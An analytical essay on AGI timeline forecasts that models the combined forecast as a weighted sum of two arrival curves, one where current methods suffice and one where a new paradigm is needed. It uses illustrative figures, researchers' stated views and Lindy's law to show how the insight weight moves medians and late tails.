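# How the probability that AI needs a new paradigm shapes timeline forecasts: medians, late tails and the chance of no arrival

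## What a timeline forecast contains, and where the need for a new paradigm enters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. No test for it is universally accepted, and forecasters' definitions vary widely in strictness, so a predicted date means little without the definition behind it. A full timeline forecast gives a probability to every possible arrival date, including dates after 2100, and to the possibility that nobody ever builds AGI. This spread of probabilities is called a timeline distribution. Newspapers usually print only a single year.

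Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from disagreement about whether current methods can produce it. The leading AI systems of 2026 are built in broadly the same way. Engineers train a very large neural network on huge quantities of text and other data, then train it further by trial and error. AGI could be years away if more computing power and steady refinement of these methods are enough, but if researchers must first discover something new, the search could take decades or fail. Most forecasters are unsure whether such a discovery is needed, and the probability they assign to needing one affects their whole distribution of arrival dates, especially its late tail.

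### How to read the distribution

In an example with invented figures, a forecaster counting from January 2027 is certain that current methods are enough to reach AGI, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving within six years. Her probability distribution for the waiting time is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.6. Lognormal distributions suit waiting times because they exclude negative values and have a longer tail on the right than on the left.

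Her forecast can be drawn as a probability density curve. The curve's height at a date shows how concentrated the probability is around that date, and the area under the curve between two dates is the chance of arrival between them. The peak is the mode, the most likely time of arrival, which in her forecast is early 2031, 4.2 years from the start.

The other way is to plot the running total as an arrival curve, F(t), which gives the probability that AGI has arrived by time t. Her curve is at 12% in January 2030, 50% in January 2033 and 80% in January 2037. Subtracting the first figure from the last gives a 68% chance of arrival between January 2030 and January 2037. The median is the date when the curve reaches 50%, and the 90th percentile is the date when it reaches 90%, which for her is late 2039. Although her median is January 2033, she gives only about a 10% chance of arrival during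 2033, so it would be a mistake to read the median as a prediction that AGI will arrive that year.

A second invented forecaster is certain that AGI needs a discovery nobody has made. He gives 15% to never and spreads the other 85% over a lognormal distribution with a median of 40 years and a log standard deviation of 0.8. His arrival curve climbs slowly and levels off at 85%. It crosses 50% after about 48 years, in late 2074, because that 50% has to come from the 85% he gives to arrival. If he assumes that AGI does arrive, his median is 40 years, or 2067. Both medians are valid, though they differ by almost eight years. His curve never reaches 90%, so he has no 90th percentile. He also has no finite average date, which is one reason forecasters quote medians.

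### What counts as a new paradigm

A forecaster who is less certain than these two people has to weigh two cases. In the *sufficiency branch*, scaling up and incrementally improving current methods is enough to reach AGI. In the *insight branch*, AGI needs a new paradigm that nobody has found yet. The *insight weight*, q, is the probability of the insight branch, so the sufficiency branch has probability 1 − q.

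AI researchers use "paradigm" loosely to mean a basic way of building systems, which can be narrow or broad. A large language model is a network trained to predict text. Nearly all such models use the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that also works on images and sound. Transformers are one form of deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns through a long series of small corrections to its internal numbers. Deep learning is the most successful part of the older and wider field of neural networks. These categories are roughly nested, though one can build a language model without a transformer. The wider the paradigm, the less likely it is that AGI lies outside it, so someone could consistently put q at 90% for language models, 50% for transformers and 5% for deep learning.

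At the broad end, Matthew Barnett posted the question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events. In October 2024 the median answer of 267 forecasters was 95%, which looks like an insight weight of 5%. The mean was 84.8%, which looks like a weight of about 15%. Since the mean was well below the median, a minority must have answered far lower than the rest. A copy of the question from November 2024 shows the same median and a mean of 85.1%. These figures are now almost two years old.

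Even in 2024 they were a poor guide to whether current methods suffice. Barnett's wording presupposes that there will be a first AGI, so it excludes futures without one. This matters slightly. With q at 50% and the second forecaster's 15% chance of never, excluding those futures raises the share of the sufficiency branch from 50% to 54%. The breadth of the term "deep learning" matters much more, because the answer to Barnett's question would still be yes even if AGI took a discovery as large as the transformer.

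Yann LeCun's views show how far apart the two ends can be. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told AFP that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). The systems he wants to build instead learn to predict how the physical world changes, but they are neural networks too. He could therefore answer yes to Barnett and still put q close to 100% for language models. One researcher quoted in the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026) takes a position in between, saying he is "pretty sure" that the transformer is not the last thing. His remark doesn't give a value for q, because a better architecture can come along without being necessary.

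A second boundary, between a refinement and a discovery, is harder to draw. Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, two writers on AI risk, argue about it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Demski counts two changes of direction in recent years. In late 2022 OpenAI added training on human judgements to plain text prediction. Reasoning models followed in 2024, trained by working through long chains of reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check. He treats both as evidence that the laboratories can change course when a method stops producing gains. But anyone who said in early 2023 that text prediction alone would not reach AGI could cite the same two changes as proof that something new was needed. *AGI, ASI, A*I* makes a similar point by asking where the field would be if researchers had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing else.

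Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, blurs the line between scaling and innovation. He told the newsletter Big Technology that scaling up "also involves innovation". That is a fair description of the work, but it leaves q with very little meaning. If every step counts as a refinement once it has worked, current methods will always turn out to have been enough. A forecaster can avoid this by fixing the list of current methods on the day of the forecast and naming the smallest past discovery that would count as a new paradigm. For Barnett's question, that discovery is deep learning. Hassabis's example of a big leap is the transformer, a smaller discovery, so his q should be higher for that reason alone.

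### Values that people have stated

In July 2025, Demis Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*) that it was "kind of 50/50 whether new things are needed" to reach AGI or whether scaling existing methods will be enough. His standard for AGI is strict. The system must consistently match all the cognitive functions of the brain, whereas today's systems are excellent at some things and badly flawed at others. He suggested testing a system on tens of thousands of cognitive tasks, then giving a few hundred of the world's best experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw.

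In the same conversation, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Because he put half the probability on scaling being enough and half on a discovery being needed, the chances of arrival by 2030 within those two branches must add up to 100%. If scaling has an 80% chance of producing AGI by 2030 in the first branch, AGI must have a 20% chance of arriving by then in the second. So unless he was certain that scaling would finish by 2030 wherever it suffices, he must have thought the missing ideas could come quickly. He and the invented forecaster with the 48-year wait could agree that AGI needs a discovery but disagree widely about when it would arrive.

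How firmly he holds the 50% is less clear. He introduced it with "we don't know", and people tend to give even odds when they have no view. His other statements are mixed. He told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that AGI "may require one or two more new breakthroughs". *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), Stellar Moments' web summary of a Bloomberg interview, also reports even odds, this time on whether transformers alone are enough for AGI, but only in paraphrase. It does quote him on a small number of breakthroughs, fewer than five, that he could imagine "still need to happen", which taken literally implies a q well above one half.

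He told Fridman that about half of DeepMind's resources go to new ideas and the rest to scaling. That 50% is a share of the budget, but it is easy to mistake for his 50% probability estimate. A laboratory could sensibly spend half its money on a possibility it considers only 10% likely, if the payoff were large enough or its rivals were neglecting it.

By October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. AGI there still means a system with the brain's full cognitive range. In April he had listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems researchers had yet to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He may now trust scaling more, or he may think the missing pieces are closer,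 so the shorter forecast does not show that his q has fallen.

Demski gives no value for q, but one of his forecasts suggests an upper limit. Benson-Tilsen reports that Demski gives a probability of around 50% to AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit by 2029, which is a more demanding event than AGI. If a search for a new paradigm could not succeed by then, all of that 50% would have to come from the sufficiency branch, so q could be at most 50%. If a search could succeed by then, q could be higher. Demski doubts that language models have a fundamental defect that only really new ideas could repair. One of his reasons is the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child hears. Entrants reached roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with adjusted transformers and repeated passes over the data, so he thinks it may be possible to fix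 today's models' need for enormous amounts of data within the paradigm.

Benson-Tilsen's q is clearly high, though he puts no number on it. He thinks a strong mind takes many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a vast search with rich feedback, and that people have found few of them so far. He points to AI's weak performance on truly novel tasks, and to how much more a human would do with the knowledge a language model already has. Systems have improved at research-level mathematics since this 2025 exchange, which weakens the first observation more than the second. Demski admits that his median for superintelligence has been single-digit years away after talking with some colleagues and decades away after talking with others, including Benson-Tilsen. A swing that large looks more like a change of branch than an adjustment of dates within one. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI,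 declined to commit himself. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying "it's hard to know what we need".

The figure that sceptics cite most often is a share of people, not a probability. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field. More than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune. This does not mean that they put the chance of failure at 75%. Suppose that three-quarters of them each gave scaling a probability of success between 0 and 50%, and the other quarter gave it between 50% and 100%. The average would then lie between 12.5% and 62.5%, which would put the average insight weight between 37.5% and 87.5%. Hassabis's even odds fall within that range.

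The sample is also a reason for some caution. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67% of the 475 participants came mainly from academia and 53% from North America. Participants also chose which themes to answer. Only 31% took the questions on embodied AI, for example, and AAAI (2025) warned of self-selection in that chapter. The Decoder's headline also narrows the claim. Respondents judged current AI approaches in general, which include more than language models, and doubting current approaches in general is a stronger claim than doubting language models alone.

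### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Many published timeline models leave out q. The modeller extends a trend, such as growth in computing power or in the difficulty of the tasks that AI completes, and reads off the date at which it reaches a level that stands for AGI. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes an informal version from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, in which 2026 or 2027 looks plausible if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are increasing. In another informal version, Demski places GPT-1 (2018) at the writing level of an elementary-school pupil, GPT-4 (2023) at an undergraduate's and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at a graduate student's, and notes that at a similar pace AI would soon pass the best humans in every field.

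Benson-Tilsen answered that these models learn from text that humans wrote, so progress could stall somewhere within the range of human ability. Demski conceded that this invalidates the argument as he had written it, and pointed instead to the laboratories' record of finding new training methods. Every such projection assumes that the methods behind the trend will keep working all the way to AGI. It therefore describes only the sufficiency branch, and its median is conditional on that assumption. An unconditional forecast must also cover the futures in which the assumption fails.

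The first invented forecaster's curve is a conditional forecast in this sense, with a median of January 2033. Someone could accept that curve but put q at 50% and expect the insight branch to go as slowly as the second forecaster does. In that branch the chance of AGI by January 2033 is under 1%, so her overall chance by that date is about 25%, half the 50% implied by the model's median. She can reach this figure while accepting all of the model's data and arithmetic.

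## Writing the forecast as a weighted sum of two arrival curves

The 25% in that example comes from a general rule. AGI can arrive by time t in a world where current methods suffice or in a world where it takes a new paradigm, but not in both. So the chance of arrival by t is the sum of two products, each the probability of a branch times the chance of arrival by t within that branch. With F_S(t) for the arrival curve of the sufficiency branch and F_N(t) for that of the insight branch, the forecast is

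F(t) = (1 − q) × F_S(t) + q × F_N(t)

This is the law of total probability. It holds at every date and for curves of any shape, as long as the two branches don't overlap and together cover every possibility.

We can use the two invented forecasters' curves, with hers (median six years) as F_S and his (15% chance of no arrival) as F_N. In the last column of the table, q is 50%. All the figures are illustrative.

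| Years from January 2027 | F_S | F_N | F, with q at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (January 2032) | 38.1% | 0.4% | 19.2% |
| 10 (January 2037) | 80.3% | 3.5% | 41.9% |
| 20 (January 2047) | 97.8% | 16.4% | 57.1% |
| 40 (January 2067) | 99.9% | 42.5% | 71.2% |
| 73 (January 2100) | over 99.9% | 65.8% | 82.9% |

The sufficiency branch accounts for 40 of the 42 percentage points at ten years. After 2067, almost all of the remaining rise in the combined curve comes from the insight branch. The formula averages probabilities at a fixed date, so the combined median is not the average of the two branch medians. Those medians are 6 and 48 years, which average to 27, but the combined curve reaches 50% after about 14 years.

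The same formula can be rearranged as F(t) = F_S(t) − q × (F_S(t) − F_N(t)), which shows that the effect of q depends on the gap between the two curves. At ten years the curves are 77 points apart, so adding ten points to q lowers the forecast by almost eight points. Someone who expected the missing paradigm to arrive almost immediately could put q at 90% and barely change the forecast, because F_N would then be close to F_S. Forecasters therefore can't tell how much a high q matters until they have also estimated F_N.

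### The curve for current methods

The oldest way to build F_S is to compare computers with brains. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the history of this approach. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted AGI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach and each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing power needed to train a brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computing power. Her median was 2050. Tom Davidson and the research institute Epoch AI later built models that set the requirement the same way, but they assumed that progress speeds up as AI takes over research work.

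A brain comparison gives an estimate of the computing power that a good enough algorithm would need. It doesn't show whether anyone has that algorithm, so it belongs in F_S only if current methods are already good enough. The same estimate can also go into F_N, as a reason to think that a lack of computing power won't hold up a new idea.

Trend models are simpler. Suppose that today's systems are 12 doublings short of AGI, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, and that each doubling takes six months. The wait is then 12 × 0.5 = 6 years. Both inputs are uncertain, but if they are independent and lognormal, their product is also lognormal, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If the log standard deviation is 0.5 for the number of doublings and 0.33 for the doubling time, it is √(0.5² + 0.33²), or about 0.6, for the wait. This distribution is the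 F_S in the table. The inputs are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones.

### The curve for a missing discovery

F_N depends on two waits, one for the discovery and another for developing it into AGI. Let H(t) be the chance that someone has made the discovery by time t. If development always takes L years, F_N(t) = H(t − L), which is the discovery curve moved L years to the right. If L is uncertain, the forecaster averages H(t − L) over the possible values of L, weighting each by its probability.

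Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, offers a starting point for H. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains that he treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The classic way to estimate such a chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures and no successes, the probability of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). When we multiply the chances of failure for the next t years, most terms cancel, and the probability of still having no success is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + t). The yearly chance of success falls over time because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

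Davidson found severe problems with Laplace's rule when he applied it to AGI. The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, and in the early years of an effort its estimate depends on whether a trial lasts a day, a year or 30 years. He replaced it with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability, how slowly it changes with evidence, when serious effort began and how long a trial lasts.

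Davidson's framework can also be applied to the search for a paradigm, where the result depends heavily on the first-trial probability. After nine years of failure, Laplace's rule gives a median wait of ten more years. Starting from a 1% chance in the first year, with everything else the same, gives a median of 108 years. There is some historical support for low starting values. In the discussion of his *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson mentions listing some of the best examples of quick and dramatic technological progress. The milestones on that list took more than 50 years on average, and the list left out the many projects that failed.

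### Lindy's law and its long tail

The blogger Scott Alexander arrives at much shorter waits. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, posted in May 2026, he accepts for the sake of argument that large language models (LLMs) can't become AGI, but denies that this puts AGI far off. He thinks the wait depends on how big a paradigm change AGI needs. LeCun would keep deep learning, so his missing step is about as big as the invention of the LLM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, which is a bigger step. Alexander dates the transformer and the LLM to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, nine and sixteen years before he wrote.

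He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains it with a geyser. An eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago. The formula assumes that the present is a random point in the gap between two events, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If t0 years have passed, the remaining wait exceeds t only when that share is below t0/(t0 + t), which has probability t0/(t0 + t). Alexander's 22% chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years matches this formula, since 1 − 7/9 ≈ 22%. The formula is Laplace's rule again, apart from a one-year offset.

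The survival probability falls to one half at t0, so the median is nine years for a step as big as the LLM and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. It falls to 75% at t0/3, so the 25th percentiles are 3 years and 5.3 years. That is about as soon as people who trust LLMs expect AGI, and Alexander wants his readers to make this comparison. He regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and AI systems will join the search.

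The same formula has a very long tail. The chance that the discovery still hasn't come after the 73 years to January 2100 is 9/82, or 11%, for t0 = 9, and 16/89, or 18%, for t0 = 16. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the mean wait is infinite. The mean is the area under the whole survival curve, and for t0 = 9 the area over the first T years is 9 × ln(1 + T/9), which grows without limit as T increases. It is 20 years if T is 73, 42 if T is 1,000, and 105 if T is a million.

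Other commenters objected to the starting point. In 2018, Lindy's law would have predicted the next paradigm within about a year. In 2007, 40 years after the multi-layer perceptron (1967), it would have predicted another 40-year wait, just before modern deep learning arrived in 2010. Alexander replied that he wants the average time between breakthroughs and would give recent ones more weight, since conditions may have changed. That is reasonable, but it is no longer Lindy's law, and it requires listing the gaps and deciding which ones count. One reader preferred 40 to 50 years for a step as big as deep learning, because the last one took that long. Another noted that the gaps have been shrinking.

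A technical comment casts more doubt on the tail estimate. Lindy's law is Bayesian inference from a Pareto prior, and changing the prior's exponent changes the ratio of future to past. Squaring the survival formula cuts the median from nine years to 3.7 and the chance of a wait beyond 2100 from 11% to about 1%. Taking its square root instead raises them to 27 years and 33%. A forecaster can't determine the right exponent from one unfinished gap, so the 11% mostly reflects the choice of prior.

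Even so, Alexander's curve is a useful alternative to the slow F_N in the table. The fast-insight variant of the example takes his nine-year search and adds three years of development, which gives F_N(t) = (t − 3)/(t + 6) after the third year. The probability of arrival in the insight branch is then 18% after 5 years, 44% after 10, 65% after 20, 80% after 40 and 89% by January 2100. With q still at 50% and F_S unchanged, the overall forecast at ten years rises from 42% to 62%.

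### How long development would take

Three years is a more cautious assumption than Alexander's. The transformer took five years to produce ChatGPT, but he thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which the laboratories have now done. So if someone finds a new paradigm in 2030, any frontier laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. He also suggests that a new paradigm would begin wherever LLMs stop working and continue at the same rate, after a few months in which the laboratories try out ideas they already have. On that view, F_N is F_S with a short delay, and q hardly affects the forecast.

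This second claim is much stronger than the nine-year median and hard to reconcile with it. Nine years is far too long if the laboratories already have the right proposal, but if they don't, a few months of trying things out won't find it. Alexander also writes that frontier laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works, in which case much of the search may not have started. A commenter gave a partial answer, arguing that smaller laboratories that can't compete on scale have strong reasons to pursue odd ideas now.

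Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects a short development period for a different reason. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, which he defines as AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially all domains. He puts the next paradigm "probably 5 to 25 years" away. His evidence that such a paradigm exists is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system that nobody yet understands and whose design fits into a small genome. Once the new paradigm does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take 0 to 2 years and 0 to 30 person-years of research. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.

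Those numbers differ because Byrnes thinks the two kinds of system learn differently. Imitating human text makes LLMs useful early but, as Benson-Tilsen also argued, may limit how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the work would come before anyone outside the field noticed, and going from human level to far beyond it would take little extra. He guesses that training would need about one consumer gaming chip. So his development period, unlike Alexander's, stays short even if today's data centres turn out to be useless. Both the cortex argument and the chip estimate are contested.

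If Byrnes's "probably" means 80% and the wait is lognormal, his range implies a median of about 11 years from 2025 and a roughly 0.1% chance of a wait beyond 2100. Alexander's median is similar, but his chance of a wait beyond 2100 is 11%. Byrnes says he can't rule out longer waits, so the thin tail comes more from the assumed lognormal shape than from his view. Comparing views of F_N by their medians alone can miss large differences in their tails.

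In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one reader saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years if LLMs stall, given how long neuroscientists have looked for the brain's core algorithm. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that a training run with about as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10²³, cost about $200,000 and should cost around $30,000 five years later. Many more people can therefore afford to experiment at that scale, and a new paradigm could build on LLMs even if LLMs aren't enough. The reader asked why he chose one lifetime as the yardstick and not the whole of evolution, which would need far more operations. Greenblatt gave some weight to both, and put the probability of AGI within a decade at around 20% if the current wave of progress fizzles. This is almost a direct estimate of F_N(10), and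 it falls between the slow curve's 3.5% and the fast curve's 44%.

Bouchard (2025) rejects even that in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, arguing that nobody can tell how long the discovery will take and that even an early one would be extremely unlikely to become a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes replied that LLMs went from a paper or two to solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems in seven years, which would have sounded just as absurd in 2018, so he would start from even odds on seven years. Bouchard answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years, and that even optimists were allowing another two to seven, for a total of nine to fourteen. LeCun had said that his own research plan, published in 2022, would take "at least a decade and probably much more".

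When pressed for a reason, Bouchard conceded that the seven-year judgement was an intuition. The LLM example is enough to show that a probability near zero is overconfident, but it doesn't justify even odds, since it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded. Bouchard supports the claim that discovery has no schedule with a point from the physicist David Deutsch, that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it. But a forecaster who accepts this should draw a wide F_N, with some probability on early dates as well as late ones.

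They also disagreed about how much of today's infrastructure would carry over to a new paradigm. Byrnes listed software tools, experts in parallel computing, and far more computing power than researchers had in 2018. Another participant compared this to expecting Google's work on web search to speed up LLMs. Byrnes partly agreed, but noted that cloud tools from the "big data" years later helped deep learning. Bouchard agreed that general-purpose tools would carry over but doubted that the rest would. A reader of Byrnes's essay wondered whether graphics chips would still be the right hardware.

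With Alexander's nine-year search, the insight branch has a 50% chance of producing AGI within ten years if development takes one year, 25% if it takes seven, and zero if it takes ten. (A forecaster who gives equal odds to one year and ten should average 50% and zero to get 25%. Using the average development time, 5.5 years, would give 33%.) By 2100 the difference has almost vanished, with an 11% chance that the branch still hasn't produced AGI in the one-year case and 12.5% in the ten-year case. The argument about infrastructure therefore matters for the next decade or two but has almost no bearing on the late tail.

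### Where two branches are too few

So far the insight branch has needed only one discovery. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* argues that several deep, fundamental discoveries are needed, that there is no sign any of them is close, and that they could easily take many decades. Suppose that AGI needs k discoveries, that researchers look for all of them at once, and that each search independently follows Alexander's nine-year curve. The chance of having them all by time t is then (t/(t + 9)) raised to the power k. The median is 9 years for one discovery, 22 for two and 35 for three, and the chance of a wait beyond 2100 rises from 11% to 21% to 29%. The curve for three of these quick searches is close to the slow forecaster's curve. The wait would be longer if the searches had to follow one another, and shorter if a general surge in research sped up all of them.

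A forecaster can also estimate how much is missing instead of asking whether AI needs a new paradigm. Alexander's comparison of an LLM-sized step with a deep-learning-sized one is already a rough scale. Suppose someone gives 50% to nothing missing, 30% to a step as big as the LLM and 20% to one as big as deep learning. With no development time, the chance of arrival after 2100 is 0.3 × 11% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 7%. This person's q is 50% if an LLM-sized step counts as a new paradigm and 20% if only a deep-learning-sized one does, but their beliefs and final forecast are the same either way. On a continuous scale, the sum becomes an integral over the amount missing, and q is the probability that this amount exceeds the forecaster's chosen cut-off.

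A third branch is worth treating separately when it has its own causes. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a forum post, describes a future in which LLMs stop short of AGI but become extremely capable at some things while remaining incapable of new ideas. Such systems might shorten the search for the missing insight by doing everything in research except having the idea. If 20 of the 50 percentage points on the example's insight branch go to this future, with the fast curve, and the other 30 go to the slow curve, the forecast at ten years rises from 42% to 50%, and the chance of arrival by 2100 rises from 83% to 87%. The two-branch formula gives the same answers if F_N is the weighted average of the fast and slow curves, but a forecaster who writes down only one F_N may forget the middle case. Such systems could also change the world a great deal before AGI arrives, which a forecast of AGI's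 arrival date doesn't capture.

Shared causes are harder to handle. The formula doesn't require the two branches to have independent timings, but each curve has to describe the world in its own branch. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten expects an economic crash and a collapse in AI investment if scaling fails. In that case, forecasters couldn't assume today's budgets when drawing F_N. A reply argued that demand for existing AI would keep data centres running, and that the economy had stayed steady when scaling seemed to stall around 2024.

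Growth in computing power can affect q as well as both curves, because how far current methods can go depends partly on how far they can be scaled. Suppose that growth is equally likely to continue or to stall. If it continues, q is 30% and the sufficiency branch has a 90% chance of producing AGI within ten years. If it stalls, q is 70% and that chance is 50%. Multiplying the average probability that current methods suffice (50%) by the branch's average chance of producing AGI (70%) gives a contribution of 35 percentage points. The correct contribution is the average of 0.7 × 90% and 0.3 × 50%, which is 39 points, because current methods suffice mostly in worlds where computing power keeps growing.

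## How far the median moves when the weight changes

The median of the combined forecast is the waiting time m at which the weighted sum of the two curves reaches one half:

(1 − q) × F_S(m) + q × F_N(m) = 1/2

This equation rarely has a neat solution, but a computer can find m by trial and error. The table gives illustrative values of m for the two invented forecasters' curves, which have medians of 6 and 47.8 years.

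| q | Median wait (years) | Gap between the curves at the median (points) | Density at the median (points per year) | Added wait per ten points of q (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 49 | 11.08 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 61 | 7.14 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 10.1 | 77 | 3.07 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 14.0 | 84 | 1.53 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 21.0 | 80 | 1.02 | 7.9 |
| 70% | 28.7 | 71 | 0.97 | 7.3 |
| 80% | 35.6 | 62 | 0.95 | 6.6 |
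| 100% | 47.8 | 50 | 0.86 | 5.8 |

Raising q from zero to 50% adds eight years to the median. Raising it from 50% to 100% adds another 34.

### A formula for the movement

When a forecaster raises q by one percentage point, that point of probability moves from the sufficiency branch to the insight branch. At the old median, the combined curve drops by 1% of the gap between F_S and F_N. It therefore reaches 50% later, and the delay depends on how steeply it is climbing. Its steepness is the density of the combined forecast, f(m) = (1 − q) × f_S(m) + q × f_N(m), where f_S and f_N are the slopes of the two branch curves. Differentiating the first equation with respect to q gives

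F_N(m) − F_S(m) + f(m) × dm/dq = 0

which rearranges to

dm/dq = [F_S(m) − F_N(m)] / f(m)

The numerator measures how much the branches differ in the chance of arrival by the median date. The denominator measures how much probability lies close to that date. With q at 50%, the branches differ by 84 points, so raising q by one point lowers the curve by 0.84 points. The curve is climbing by 1.53 points a year, so the median moves a little over six months later. With q at zero, the same increase would move it about 16 days.

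Most of this difference comes from the density. Across the table, the gap stays between 49 and 84 points, while the density falls to a thirteenth of its starting value. The median is sensitive to q mainly where there is little probability near the median. The last column gives the rate at a single value of q, so it can be inaccurate for larger changes in q. At 50% the rate is 5.5 years per ten points, but going from 50% to 60% adds 7 years because the curve keeps flattening.

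Economists use the same formula for wages. In *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009) estimate how a given quantile of the wage distribution changes when the share of unionised workers rises. They take the difference between union and non-union workers in the chance of earning more than the wage at that quantile, and divide it by the density of wages there. They note that the result generally differs from the gap between the two groups' own quantiles. In the running example, the gap between the two medians is 42 years, so the median rises by an average of 4.2 years for every ten points of q, but the rate varies from 0.4 years to 7.9 over the range.

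Firpo and colleagues assume that changing the share leaves the wage distribution within each group unchanged. Forecasters can't always make the equivalent assumption. Someone who raises q because the latest models disappointed her will probably also expect slower progress in the worlds where current methods suffice. Her F_S then shifts later too, and her median moves further than the formula implies.

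### Why one half matters

If the branches are far apart in time, two approximations give the median m without a computer. When q is below 50%, the insight branch has contributed little by the median date, so F_N(m) is close to zero and m is roughly the date at which F_S reaches 0.5/(1 − q). When q is above 50%, arrival within the sufficiency branch is almost certain by the median date, so F_S(m) is close to one and m is roughly the date at which F_N reaches (q − 0.5)/q.

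With q at 40%, the first approximation puts the median at the 83rd percentile of F_S, which is 10.7 years. This is later than the exact median of 10.1 years because the approximation leaves out the few early arrivals in the insight branch. With q at 60%, the second approximation puts the median where F_N reaches 16.7%, which is at 20.2 years. This is earlier than the exact median of 21.0 years because the approximation counts a few arrivals in the sufficiency branch that haven't happened by then.

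The first approximation is also an upper limit on the median. Even if the insight branch never produced AGI, a forecaster with this F_S and a q of 40% would have a median of 10.7 years. Raising her q from zero to 40% therefore adds at most 4.7 years to her median, however pessimistic she is about new paradigms. The upper limit on the median is 13.4 years with q at 45% and 20.7 years with q at 49%, and there is no limit once q reaches 50%.

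At a q of 50%, the first approximation puts the median at the 100th percentile of F_S, and the second puts it at the start of F_N. Suppose current methods will produce AGI within 15 years if they can produce it at all, and a new paradigm would take at least 30. Then the median falls before year 15 if q is 49% and after year 30 if q is 51%. At 50%, every date in between is a median, and the formula for dm/dq doesn't apply because the density there is zero. The running example has no such jump because its branches overlap, and its median rises from 10 to 14 to 21 years as q goes from 40% to 60%.

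Measured in years, the median's sensitivity to q doesn't fall much after that. It is greatest near 60%, and even at 100% a point of q moves the median more than at 50%, because the slow forecaster spreads his probability thinly over many decades. The middle of the range stands out only in proportional terms. Raising q from 40% to 60% doubles the wait, whereas raising it from zero to 20% lengthens the wait by a fifth, and from 80% to 100% by a third.

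### Whether a modest change can add decades

In the running example, a ten-point change in q always moves the median by less than eight years. This result depends on how slow the insight branch is, so the next table compares the example with a faster and a slower variant. The fast variant uses the nine-year search from Astral Codex Ten plus three years of development. The slow variant keeps the example's 15% chance of no arrival but doubles the median wait, if AI does arrive, from 40 years to 80. F_S is the same in all three.

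| q | Median, fast insight (years) | Median, running example (years) | Median, slow insight (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 40% | 7.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 14.0 | 18.7 |
| 60% | 8.2 | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| 70% | 8.9 | 28.7 | 57.0 |
| 80% | 9.7 | 35.6 | 71.1 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 47.8 | 95.6 |

In the slow variant, raising q from 50% to 60% adds about 22 years to the median, so a modest change can move it by decades. But raising q from 20% to 40% in the same variant adds just over three years. In the fast variant, raising q from zero to 100% adds only six years, because the branches differ by just 32 points at the median for q = 50%, and the curve there is four times as steep as in the running example.

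A change in q therefore moves the median by decades only if q is around one half and the insight branch is slow. Raising q from 50% to 60% adds a decade once the insight branch's median, given arrival, reaches about 50 years. When the insight branch is slow and q is very high, the median is still fairly sensitive to q in absolute terms (going from 80% to 100% adds 24 years), but it is already most of a lifetime away.

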